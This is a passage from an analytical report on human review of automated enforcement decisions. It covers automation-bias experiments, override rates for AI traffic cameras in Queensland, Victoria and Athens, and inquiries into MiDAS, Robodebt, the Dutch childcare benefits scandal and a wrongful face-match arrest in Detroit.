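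A third group, which saw no AI output, was about as inclined to answer "match" as the verdict group. This probably means that rare mismatches cause the bias and that scores partly counteract it. The result supports showing reviewers a calibrated score instead of only a verdict, but a badly calibrated score of 0.95 could mislead them more than the word "flag".

### Telling the reviewer that the system deferred

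Learning to defer usually assumes that people judge a deferred case as they would judge any other. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested that assumption with photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Participants had to say whether an animal was present, which is difficult when the animal is distant or camouflaged.

A group of AI models scored each photograph, and the system deferred to a person when the score fell in a middle range where the models were less reliable than people. This sent about 1% of photographs to a person, which the researchers estimated would cut human work from about 302 hours a month to 3. On past data, the models were 97.2% accurate and individual volunteers were 96.1% accurate, so combining them looked promising.

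The researchers then showed 80 deferred photographs to 198 people recruited online, choosing the photographs so that the models were right on exactly half. Each person saw 20 photographs under each of four conditions. Two of the accuracy figures below are approximate because they are worked out from the reported averages:

| | Model's prediction hidden | Model's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 56% |
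| Told that the model deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

People were more accurate when they were told that the AI had deferred, but less accurate when they were shown its prediction. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder once they knew a photograph was difficult, but the experiment did not record how long people took.

Showing people the model's prediction did harm because the photographs it got wrong tended to be hard for people too. When the model was right, most people already agreed with it, so seeing its answer raised their accuracy by only 5.1 percentage points. When it was wrong, more of them were unsure or disagreed, and seeing its answer lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, which is below the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

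Accuracy on these deferred photographs was low in every condition. It is not directly comparable with the 96.1% figure, which came from different people and a much easier mix of photographs. But if a system sends officers mostly cases that people also find hard, an authority that estimates the value of review from its officers' average accuracy will greatly overestimate that value.

Bondi and colleagues doubt that the exact pattern will hold for other data, uses or levels of expertise. Two experts on the Serengeti photographs also did better when they knew about the deferral, but the other effects differed between them.

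*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), a later trial with 259 clinicians, found a less welcome effect. The clinicians read written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which are treated differently. The clinicians judged three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw an AI prediction for every condition. For the other group, the researchers hid all the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you".

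The next table covers only the conditions on which the AI's prediction was wrong or would have been hidden. Its last row applies the running example's costs to a case with a 50% chance of a violation, as if the clinicians were enforcement officers with the same error rates:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Absent conditions wrongly treated | 40% | 55% | 41% |
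| Present conditions left untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Expected cost if this were enforcement | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.5 |

Hiding the predictions returned unnecessary treatment to its original level but did not reduce missed treatment. Clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the trial was too small to test that difference properly. Every clinician did the cases without AI first, so tiredness or loss of interest could explain part of the change.

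A wrongful penalty is the worse mistake in the enforcement example, although in medicine the worse mistake may be missing a treatable illness. Hiding the wrong predictions therefore undoes almost all of the harm they cause in enforcement. Review is still a poor choice for such cases, because dismissing them would cause a harm of only 0.5. With the unaided clinicians' error rates, review would be worthwhile only when the probability of a violation is between about 0.90 and 0.92, and with either set of AI-assisted rates it never would be. These figures are rough, since the 40% rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 67% and the trial concentrated on cases that had misled the AI.

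Bondi's participants saw either all of the model's output or none of it, whereas Jabbour's clinicians saw some predictions and not others. Many enforcement files would be more like those in Jabbour's study. A system might report that manure is present but abstain on when the farmer spread it, and an officer could mistake the abstention for a finding. The screen should therefore make clear that nobody has yet determined the date.

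### Remedies and their measured effects

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when people were better than the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI was better.

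Hua's result fits this pattern, since the recognition system was far more accurate than its reviewers. Human review should work better in many enforcement cases, because an officer with permits and summer photographs knows things that the software does not, and when only 12% of flags are correct, there are many errors to catch. The average is therefore a reason not to add a reviewer who has no extra information.

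**Judging before seeing the output.** *To trust or to think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people decide first, wait for the AI's answer, or ask for it. With 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong answers more than adding explanations did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so staff may well resist them. Judging first also doesn't fully prevent overreliance, since Hua's participants and Rosbach's pathologists all formed their own view first and some still abandoned correct answers. The benefit should be greater if officers can't freely change their first judgement, for example if changing it after seeing the score means sending the case to a colleague, but that is a guess.

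*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) provides the closest early evidence on requiring reviewers to give reasons. It found that people made fewer errors of both omission and commission when they knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or accuracy. Requiring written reasons might have a similar effect if somebody reads them, but otherwise reviewers can paste the same sentence into every file.

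Explaining an AI system's output is popular with designers, but the results have been disappointing. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between human-AI combinations with and without explanations. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after they were told how the algorithm worked and had practised for several rounds. Explanations can also backfire. In a 2002 study that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, Dzindolet and colleagues told participants that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had. Participants who were also told why the aid might err trusted it more. An explanation that directs reviewers to evidence they can check, such as "compare the July photograph", might work better than one that lists the model's reasons.

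**Adding known test cases.** *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) reports several attempts to stop people missing rare targets. Most failed, but a short burst of practice with common targets and immediate feedback kept people alert through a longer stretch of rare targets without feedback. An authority could begin each session with 20 closed cases, half of them false flags, and give reviewers the answer after each one. Scattering test cases through the live queue would also measure how often reviewers confirm false flags, but Wolfe and colleagues did not test that design.

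Requiring a second reviewer to agree can reduce wrongful confirmations, but it also increases missed violations. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 40% of innocent cases and misses 31% of violations, wrongful confirmations fall to 16% and missed violations rise to 52%. These figures assume that the reviewers err independently, which is hard to achieve. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that two-person crews in a flight simulation made automation errors as often as people working alone. Verdicts attributed to another human swayed Howard's volunteers as much as those attributed to a computer. A second reviewer should therefore see neither the software's verdict nor the first reviewer's, and ideally should use different evidence.

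In the crew study, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes it useful for preventing wrongful penalties, which are commission errors. General experience is a less reliable protection. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a mammogram study in which wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, and a cockpit study in which experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones.

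These experiments used different tasks and measures, so the methods they tested cannot be ranked precisely. The most promising combination for preventing wrongful penalties is to have reviewers judge each case before seeing the AI output, withhold outputs known to be unreliable, and train reviewers on mistakes the system has made. Explanations have the weakest support relative to the resources they require.

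### What laboratory tasks leave out

The Serengeti survey took about half an hour, whereas an officer may review flags for seven hours a day, with a target to meet and a backlog that grows when they check carefully. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors under an unreasonable workload are not automation bias, because the reviewer never had a practical chance to check. On that view, if an authority gives an officer 400 flags in a morning and the officer approves them without checking, the authority is responsible, and training the officer will not fix the problem.

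Experiments also make contrary evidence easy to find. The Dutch participants had it in the next row of a table, whereas an officer might have to request a permit file from another office and wait a week. Weak automation bias is probably more common when checking takes that much effort.

Trust can also build over time. Bondi's models were wrong on half the photographs people saw, and half of the AI-assisted cases in the clinicians' trial contained a prediction likely to mislead. A reviewer whose system has been right for six months has more reason to stop checking its outputs than participants in either study had. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect officials to defer more as they gain experience of systems that perform well.

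Officials also have careers to protect. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted the reliability of tools that predict reoffending but preferred to use them because doing so lowered their own professional risk. An officer who wrongly overrides a flag may have to explain why, while one who wrongly confirms it can point to the software. Survey volunteers don't face this risk. However, an official who knows that a family could lose its income may also take more care than a volunteer would.

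An authority can fill some of these gaps by running an experiment in its own review queue. It could take 400 flags that field checks have already shown to be false, mix them into ordinary work over several months, and show reviewers the software's score for a randomly chosen half. Comparing the two halves would show whether seeing the score makes the authority's staff, under their normal workload, more likely to penalise innocent people. If reviewers wrongly confirm about 40% of the 200 flags they judge without a score, the true rate is probably within seven percentage points of that.

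## Records of how often officials overrule AI outputs

Records from systems in use show what officials do when the penalties are real. The simplest measure is the *override rate*, the share of AI outputs that officials reject or change. It is easy to collect, but it cannot show whether review protects innocent people.

### What an override rate leaves out

A low override rate may mean that the system is nearly always right or that reviewers aren't looking. Suppose two offices each review 1,000 flags, of which 900 are real and 100 are false:

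| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| False flags rejected | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Real flags rejected | 10 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Innocent people penalised | 10 | 90 |

Office B could get the same result by rejecting every tenth flag without reading it. Its reviewers wrongly confirm 90% of innocent cases. With the running example's costs, review has no benefit once that rate reaches 78%.

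An authority needs to know how often its reviewers reject wrong outputs and how often they reject right ones. To calculate either rate, it has to identify wrong outputs without relying on the reviewers' verdicts.

Overrides are especially hard to evaluate when they hide the outcome, as when a judge detains a defendant whom a risk score favours releasing before trial. Comparing judges can help if the court assigns cases to them at random. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 defendants whom the score favours releasing. The first releases everyone, and 100 miss their hearings. The second detains 100 and releases 900, of whom 60 miss their hearings. The two groups should be alike, so about 40 of the 100 detained defendants would have missed theirs. Detaining 100 people at random would have caught only about 10, so the second judge was better than chance at identifying defendants who would miss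 their hearings. If 90 of the 900 had missed their hearings, the overrides would have been no better than chance. The comparison needs far more than 1,000 cases per judge to be precise, and it does not settle whether preventing about 40 missed hearings justified detaining about 60 people who would have attended.

### A software fault in Allegheny County

Sometimes a fault reveals which outputs were wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a risk score helps child welfare staff decide which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. For a time, the software miscalculated some of the inputs to the scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when the fault had made it wrong.

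According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the miscalculated information concerned families' previous contact with the child welfare system. Staff could see the mistake because the county's data systems held the correct history, and they had enough freedom to take that history into account.

This is much better evidence than an override rate, because the fault made scores wrong regardless of what staff thought of them. But a correctly calculated score can still be misleading about a particular family, so following it was not always right. Staff could also detect this kind of fault. If the model had instead given too much weight to accurate information, the files would have looked normal and staff would have had less reason to doubt the score.

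*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) concerns how staff decisions in the same county affect racial disparities. Overrides can narrow a gap between groups without being right more often, so reducing disparities is a separate test from accuracy.

### Queensland's filter

Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras have an unusually well-documented chain of review. The Queensland Audit Office gives the number of cases at each stage in 2024, from which the share kept can be calculated:

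| Who decides | Cases kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| AI software | 2.7 million of 208.4 million | 1.3% |
| Reviewers at the camera company | 137,000 of 2.7 million | 5.1% |
| State revenue office | 114,000 of 137,000 | 83% |

About one in 1,800 assessments ended in a fine. The counts are rounded, one photograph can produce separate assessments for phones and seatbelts, and the fines include some that the state later withdrew.

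The software dismisses nearly everything, defers the rest to people, and never issues a fine. The auditor explains that the large number of company reviews lets people check more of the AI's assessments while its accuracy improves. The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment Report and Independent Review* (2022) describes the cropped images shown to the company's reviewers as close-ups in which the vehicle cannot be identified, so the first reviewer is unlikely to be influenced by whose car it is. Two people at the revenue office then review each remaining case.

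The override rate is 95% at the company and 17% at the revenue office. At most 137,000 false flags can have got past the company's reviewers. If nearly all the images they rejected were innocent, they wrongly confirmed no more than about 5% of false flags, far below the rates in most of the laboratory studies. This may be partly because almost every image in their queue is innocent, which makes them more likely to reject a flag (the low-prevalence effect), but the same effect could also make them miss real offences.

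Most cases at the revenue office are probably real, so the same effect would make the remaining false flags easier to miss. The office's override rate is little help in estimating how many it misses. It rejected 23,000 of 137,000 cases, a rate of 17%. Suppose all of those were false flags. If there were 24,000 false flags in total, the office wrongly fined 1,000 people, which is 0.9% of all fines. If there were 30,000, it wrongly fined 7,000 people, or 6%, with the same override rate.

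Nobody outside the programme can tell which is closer to the truth. The transport department runs a weekly audit to check that the AI's results are consistent with human assessments, but this cannot detect mistakes that the software and the reviewers both make. The 2022 privacy review reported that the accuracy of decisions had not yet been a primary focus, and recommended analysing reviewers' accuracy over time and publishing the findings.

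In February 2025, a member of parliament asked for the system's false positive and false negative rates and the share of fines that drivers successfully contested. The transport minister gave no figures and referred the matter to the Treasurer (Queensland Parliament, *Question on Notice No. 81*, 2025). In *Harnessing AI*, Brown and Raj (2026) found no public data on how often the system flags innocent people or misses offences.

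The state auditor's criticisms were mainly about governance. The transport department had not completed the full ethical risk assessment that state policy required, so it did not know whether it had identified all the programme's risks. It also had no central list of its AI systems and had not checked whether the camera programme's oversight arrangements complied with the policy. The Auditor-General told a parliamentary committee that the policy had been in force for 12 months by the time of the audit (Queensland Parliament, *Public Briefing*, 2025). The department had assessed privacy risks earlier. In its response to the audit, reported by iTnews, it said it intended to use the state's risk assessment framework by the end of 2025.

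These failings do not show that any fines were wrong. The auditor presented the falling number of cases as insight into the programme's accuracy, but those numbers are weak evidence about the fines that remain. A proper risk assessment should have included a request for the missing error rate.

### When the photograph is unclear

A reviewer can usually tell whether a seat is empty, but the position of a seatbelt may be much harder to judge. Brown and Raj explain that Queensland's cameras use infrared light and produce grey images. Sunlight can wash out part of the picture, and a belt can blend into clothing that reflects infrared light the same way. A scarf or hijab may cover the belt completely. Nearly 75% of the state's seatbelt fines are for wearing a belt incorrectly, so reviewers often have to judge how the belt is worn as well as whether it is worn.

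Brown and Raj say that reviewers who cannot see the belt going over the shoulder treat it as being under the arm, even if they cannot see it there either. If that is right, the programme treats missing evidence as evidence of an offence, when it should abstain. Brown and Raj also suspect that the system could wrongly flag short people, pregnant women and others on whom a belt sits at an unusual angle.

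Their evidence for this is limited. The poor photographs they describe come largely from social media, where drivers are more likely to post doubtful cases than clear ones. The state has not published the reviewers' rules, so outsiders cannot check what happens to an unclear image. Publishing them could settle this part of the dispute.

Victoria runs a similar programme and has a clearer procedure for doubtful images. VAGO's *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026), a report by the state's auditor-general, describes the steps:

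1. The AI deletes images that appear to show no offence and sends the rest to the contractor, Jenoptik.
2. One member of staff makes an initial check and can reject the image.
3. A team leader checks that the camera session was valid, for example that the camera was in the right place.
4. Two people independently examine the image and must agree on the outcome. If they disagree, a team leader decides.
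5. If the two reviewers or the team leader are unsure, the image can go to Victoria Police, who decide whether to issue a fine.

Staff can also reject what the programme calls low-confidence images. Jenoptik's example of a confusing object is a wallet that looks like a phone. Police and Jenoptik meet to discuss the doubtful images Jenoptik has sent on, and Jenoptik uses the police decisions to improve its procedures.

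Between July 2023 and September 2025, the AI sent 147 images to human review for every 1,000 vehicles photographed. Jenoptik passed seven of these to the police, who issued six fines. Jenoptik therefore passed on about 5% of the images it reviewed, much like the company in Queensland, and the police issued fines for roughly 80% to 92% of those they received, allowing for rounding. VAGO concluded that the process was working as intended and reduced the risk of incorrect fines. It also found that the department responsible relied on Jenoptik's own data for some performance measures without verifying them.

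Victoria's arrangement is better than just adding another signature because the two reviewers judge separately. In Queensland, the 2022 privacy review described the last check as quality assurance of an adjudicator's decision, which suggests that the final reviewer knew that decision. The revenue office took over later and may work differently.

All these override rates leave out offences that the software missed, because people normally see only the images it flags. Victoria must delete AI-rejected images within 24 hours, or within six months if it needs them for monitoring. VAGO found that the department kept some images longer than allowed while it checked the AI's accuracy.

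The need to measure errors conflicts with the need to protect the privacy of drivers who have done nothing wrong, but six months should be long enough for a random audit. Staff could draw a sample of rejected images, judge them, record the totals and delete the photographs.

### The empty seats in Athens

Greece began piloting AI traffic cameras around Athens in March 2026. By early summer, newspapers were reporting that the software had flagged nonexistent passengers for not wearing seatbelts. The Greek newspaper To Vima reported that human reviewers had found 90% to 95% of recorded violations to be incorrect, with only 400 of 5,500 valid.

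Carscoops' *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts* gives a breakdown that makes the result look rather different. The cameras produced about 13,000 flags in April and May, and police had reviewed 5,500 of them:

| Result of police review | Flags |
|---|---|
| Valid | 400 |
| Speeding flags rejected because the law did not allow the method | 3,800 |
| Phone, seatbelt and similar flags rejected | 1,300 |

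The 3,800 speeding flags relied on a car's average speed between two points, and Greek law had no provision for fines based on that calculation. These drivers may well have been speeding, but running a search whose results nobody could lawfully use was a mistake. The authority could have avoided all 3,800 reviews by making the system abstain on average speed.

Excluding those flags, police upheld 400 of 1,700, or about 24%, if none of the valid cases involved average speed. That is still poor, but about six times the share of company-reviewed assessments that led to a fine in Queensland. The two figures cover different mixes of offences, so they cannot be used to judge which software is better. They do show that a programme can work despite a high rejection rate, provided that somebody examines the flags before any fine is issued.

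It is less certain that police did so in every case. Proto Thema, another Greek news outlet, says that violations reach the traffic police's information system and are then confirmed before they go to drivers electronically. To Vima also says that a later review discovered that there was no passenger. Carscoops, however, says that empty seats triggered automated notices and that some drivers were fined because their dark shirts blended into the belt, though it also says that officers remove thousands of false violations before tickets reach drivers. Police probably caught most of these errors in time, but the reports do not rule out some wrongful fines.

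The Athens numbers are also doubtful. Carscoops warns that the breakdown comes from leaked data. The 400 valid cases in that breakdown are hard to reconcile with the government's count of 2,453 confirmed fines between late March and late May, which is nearly the same period. The leak may cover only some cameras or offences. Nobody can calculate a reliable override rate for Athens until the police publish a full count.

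### Fines that officials withdraw later

Officials also overrule the system when they accept a driver's objection to a fine. In Greece, drivers filed 420 objections to the 2,453 fines, and the state accepted 52, which is about 12% of objections and 2% of all fines. The government cited the low acceptance rate as evidence that the system was reliable. Most of the accepted objections involved medical emergencies, which a camera cannot identify from the position of a car.

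The rate is higher in Western Australia, where WhichCar reports that the authorities overturned about 5,700 AI-camera fines, or roughly 7%, after drivers disputed them. Some drivers said that a child had briefly moved the seatbelt under an arm, or that a belt had slipped while a passenger reached for something. The photographs may have been accurate in these cases, but the police commissioner said there was "no reasonable prospect" of conviction where drivers had reasonable defences. Reviewers had therefore confirmed what the image showed without knowing enough to support a penalty.

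In New South Wales, the error rate began at 4% and later fell below 1%, according to Queensland's 2022 privacy review. Some of those errors were found through drivers' declarations and successful challenges, so the rate depends partly on how many drivers objected.

Ranking these programmes by the share of fines they withdraw would be a mistake. Western Australia may have less accurate reviewers, or it may be more willing to accept a driver's explanation. Brown and Raj put Queensland's fine at A$1,251 and the cost of bringing the camera company's engineers to court at A$8,000 to A$12,000, which a driver who loses may have to pay. Given that cost and the legal presumption that the camera was working correctly, even a driver who is sure of being innocent could sensibly pay the fine.

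Some mistakes arise after every reviewer has done their job properly. *Camera glitch leaves drivers incorrectly suspended* (Barton) reports that Queensland wrongly gave 1,842 drivers double demerit points and wrongly suspended 626 licences. The errors ran from November 2021 to August 2023. Checking the photographs again would not have revealed them, because the errors were in the demerit points and not necessarily in the finding that the drivers had broken the law. A deferral policy should therefore include checks on the penalty as well as the AI's flag.

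### Evidence, time and incentives

These cases differ most clearly in whether the reviewer has evidence that can expose the error. Allegheny's staff had the family's correct history, and an Athens officer can see that a seat is empty. A Queensland reviewer looking at a washed-out strap has nothing else to consult. A third or fourth reviewer looking at the same photograph will not have the missing information either, so such cases should end without a fine unless another image settles the question.

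Early filtering also leaves more time for each later review. If Queensland's company reviewers spent ten seconds on each of their 2.7 million assessments, the work would take 7,500 hours a year, or about five full-time staff. At a minute each, it would take 45,000 hours and 28 staff. The revenue office has only 137,000 cases, so having two people spend a minute each on every case would take about three full-time staff in total. An authority can therefore keep the first look quick if its purpose is to discard obvious mistakes, but it should protect the time of the people who make the final decision.

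Confirming a flag should also take more effort than rejecting it. In Victoria, one person can reject an image at the first check, but several must agree before a fine is issued. If an office instead required a written reason for every rejection and none for a confirmation, tired reviewers would have an incentive to confirm. For penalties, it makes more sense to require a reason when an official confirms a flag, including specific evidence such as where the belt is visible. Rejections could need only a short code, which would still let the authority distinguish a software error from an unreadable image or a missing legal basis. The confusion over Athens shows why authorities should record that distinction.

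A driver flagged by a traffic camera loses nothing while the flag waits for review, provided that no fine goes out. About 7,500 of the reported Athens flags were still waiting. Such delays do harm the public by weakening deterrence. A delay in Allegheny could leave a child in danger, and a stopped benefit would hurt the claimant from the first day. Officials in those settings have stronger reasons to decide quickly, so the camera programmes' record may not apply to them.

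Money can also distort review. Victoria expected its cameras to raise A$81 million by June 2025, and VAGO estimates they raised about A$89 million. A government that earns money from fines has some reason to tolerate wrongful ones. But VAGO notes that Victoria Police bear the cost and risk of court proceedings when a driver contests a fine. That gives police a reason to reject weak cases, though only if enough drivers are willing to go to court.

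A direct test would be better than relying on these incentives. Brown and Raj point out that authorities check speed cameras against vehicles travelling at known speeds. A state could similarly have its staff drive past seatbelt cameras with their belts properly fastened, in different clothes and at different times of day. Every image the software flagged would be a known false flag. If the state mixed 300 of these images into the ordinary queue and reviewers confirmed none, the true rate at which they wrongly confirm such images would probably be below 1%.

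## Inquiries and case reports of wrongful enforcement

Camera programmes publish counts of rejected flags but little about how reviewers missed a particular mistake. Courts and commissions of inquiry can make officials hand over files and explain their actions, so they often establish what the person who approved a penalty could see at the time.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MiDAS to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. In a lawsuit by five claimants, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* describes how it worked:

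1. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between a person's claim and what employers had reported.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, by post or through an online account.
3. If no reply came within 14 days (10 for online users), it found that the claimant had committed fraud on purpose. It made the same finding if the claimant chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if the claimant also denied any intent.
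4. It demanded the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.
5. If the claimant neither appealed nor paid, the state took the money from tax refunds and then from wages.

The finding depended on intent, which MiDAS had no means of assessing. Patti Jo Cahoo had stopped claiming by the time her questionnaire appeared in her online account, and she didn't answer it. A year later the agency charged her $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380.

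Reports on MiDAS usually give its error rate as 93%. That figure comes from the first batch of findings that the agency rechecked, in which it reversed 20,965 out of 22,427, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The final count is in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

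| How the agency made the original finding | Findings rechecked | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer flag, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The right comparison is therefore between 85% and 44%. The agency rechecked every unappealed fraud finding from the period and left out 4,955 cases that appeals had already settled. If the first batch consisted entirely of computer-decided cases, it was not typical, because the agency reversed only about 74% of the rest.

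Cases were not assigned to investigators at random, so involving a person may not be what halved the error rate. For instance, claimants who answered the questionnaire may have been more likely to reach an investigator, and their cases may have differed in other ways too.

A reversal also did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The agency says most of the people whose findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report on the cases with staff involvement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives a different main reason. In 72% of the reversals it covers, the agency had spread a person's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks, which made it look as if the person had worked while claiming. The agency reversed such findings unless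 the employer could supply weekly figures. In many of these cases, therefore, the agency lacked evidence of fraud, which is enough to make the penalty wrong.

Staff involvement often added little because staff applied the same decision rules as the software. In Michelle Davison's file, employees' names appear beside almost every step. The agency sent her questionnaire to an address where she said she no longer lived, and nobody resent it after she gave the agency her new address. She eventually won a late appeal. In Kristen Mendyk's file, an employee opened the cases, but the decisions are labeled "batch", which marks an automatic change. They went through within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness still attributed them to an examiner.

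When the agency itself rechecked the findings that had gone to an investigator, it upheld 56% of them. Under the costs in the running example, an authority without reviewers should penalise only when a finding is more than 91% likely to be correct.

MiDAS should have abstained from judging intent whenever a claimant did not reply, and deferred the case to an examiner with time to phone the claimant and ask the employer for weekly wages. The interim report suggests that such calls help, since 15% of the reversals followed new information from a claimant whom staff had reached.

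The agency had received similar advice. Its consultant, CSG, proposed that MiDAS only recommend decisions and that examiners review them. But under CSG's plan, examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the software. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. An agency lawyer, Stephen Geskey, testified that he had advised against the fraud decision rules and that his advice was not followed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*.

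The agency had some financial reason not to listen. SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reports that the agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. Claimants waited nearly nine years for a separate $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy (2024).

### Robodebt

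Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same averaging mistake on a larger scale. From 2015 to 2019, it compared the incomes that benefit recipients had declared with what their employers had told the tax office. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax data could cover a whole year. If a recipient didn't explain a discrepancy, the system divided the income the employer had reported evenly across the fortnights.

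Suppose somebody earns A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. Averaged over the whole year, their income is A$800 a fortnight. If the benefit starts to fall once income passes A$300, the system calculates an overpayment for all 13 fortnights of unemployment, although the person earned nothing during them.

InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a ‘red flag’ for watchdog* (2023) reports that a Deloitte partner who studied Robodebt for the Royal Commission described it as a "relatively basic" form of automation and found no artificial intelligence in it. A better model would not have fixed the problem, because an annual total does not contain the fortnightly figures. Cases like this are ambiguous in the sense used earlier, so the system should abstain.

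The welfare department had used the same tax data for years without this result. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), staff had selected about 20,000 files a year, those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to give more precise figures. Under Robodebt, the department planned to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, which would have taken 43 years under the old process. By late 2016 it was sending 20,000 notices a week.

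It did this by making recipients do the officer's work. People had to find evidence of what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. The designers left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Those who logged in and confirmed the annual figure got no warning that the system would then average it.

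Many recipients never replied. Only about 40% made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department could have predicted that averaging would become the normal method instead of a last resort. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts calculated by averaging, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, quote the Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying the debts during the online phase. Putting a person back in the process would not have been enough, because an officer who is only allowed to apply the average will produce the same false debt as the computer. In a manual version the department ran in 2015, staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data when nobody replied.

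The system should have deferred each discrepancy to an officer who could get fortnightly figures from the employer, and closed the case without a debt if nobody could get them. The department could not have reviewed 866,857 cases that way, but it didn't need to. The Commission thought the files already reviewed for those years had probably yielded most of the money, so the remaining ones were worth less and more likely to be false alarms.

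The scheme unlawfully recovered more than A$750 million from 380,000 people, InDaily reported. A first settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reported about 125,000 registered claimants, which makes the average about A$3,800. Payments that require an individual assessment won't start until mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme stopped.

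### Dutch childcare benefits

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning risk model to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that one of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and that the officials received no information about why an application had scored highly.

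An official who knows only that a computer gave a file a high risk score cannot tell what to investigate. The score may be high because the declared childcare hours look implausible, in which case the official should ask the childminder for records, or because the parent is not Dutch, in which case there is nothing to investigate. The official can therefore clear the family only by checking everything and finding no error. Most long benefit files contain a missing signature or a wrong date, and the tax authority often treated such mistakes as grounds for reclaiming a whole year's benefit, which could come to tens of thousands of euros.

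The Dutch officials did not know what question they were supposed to answer, so their case differs from the experiments described earlier, in which explanations did little to improve the accuracy of reviewers who already understood the question. If a system can't produce a checkable reason for a flag, such as "declared hours exceed the childminder's registered capacity", it should not send the case to a fraud investigator. It could still select files for an ordinary check, provided the families' payments continue during the check.

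The model was only part of the scandal. Many families came under suspicion because officials investigating childminding agencies treated all of an agency's clients as possible fraudsters. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 also blamed ministers, parliament and the courts for the harsh repayment rules. Removing the model would have spared only some families, and nobody has established how many.

### Arrests after a face match

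Police who use facial recognition compare a picture of a suspect with a database and get back a list of similar faces. The software usually finds somebody similar even if the culprit isn't in the database. Many American police forces therefore have a rule that a match is only an investigative lead and does not justify an arrest. Under this rule, the software must always defer to a detective, who has to find other evidence.

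Detroit's case against Robert Williams shows how police can formally follow this rule and still arrest the wrong person. After a man stole watches from a shop in 2018, a face recognition search using a blurry still from the security video returned Williams's old driving licence photograph. The report warned that the match was not grounds for arrest. Detectives put the photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who picked Williams but had not been in the shop during the theft and had only watched the same video. Police arrested Williams at home in January 2020, in front of his family, and held him for about 30 hours.

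The line-up mostly repeated the evidence from the software's match, though it appeared to be independent. The software had searched a huge collection of photos for a face resembling the one on the video, so Williams was bound to look more like the thief than the other five men did.

Suppose, for illustration, that a match leaves a 20% chance that the man is guilty, and that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If they pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, a pick raises the chance of guilt to 60%. But they might pick an innocent lookalike chosen by software 40% of the time, in which case a pick raises the chance of guilt to only 27%.

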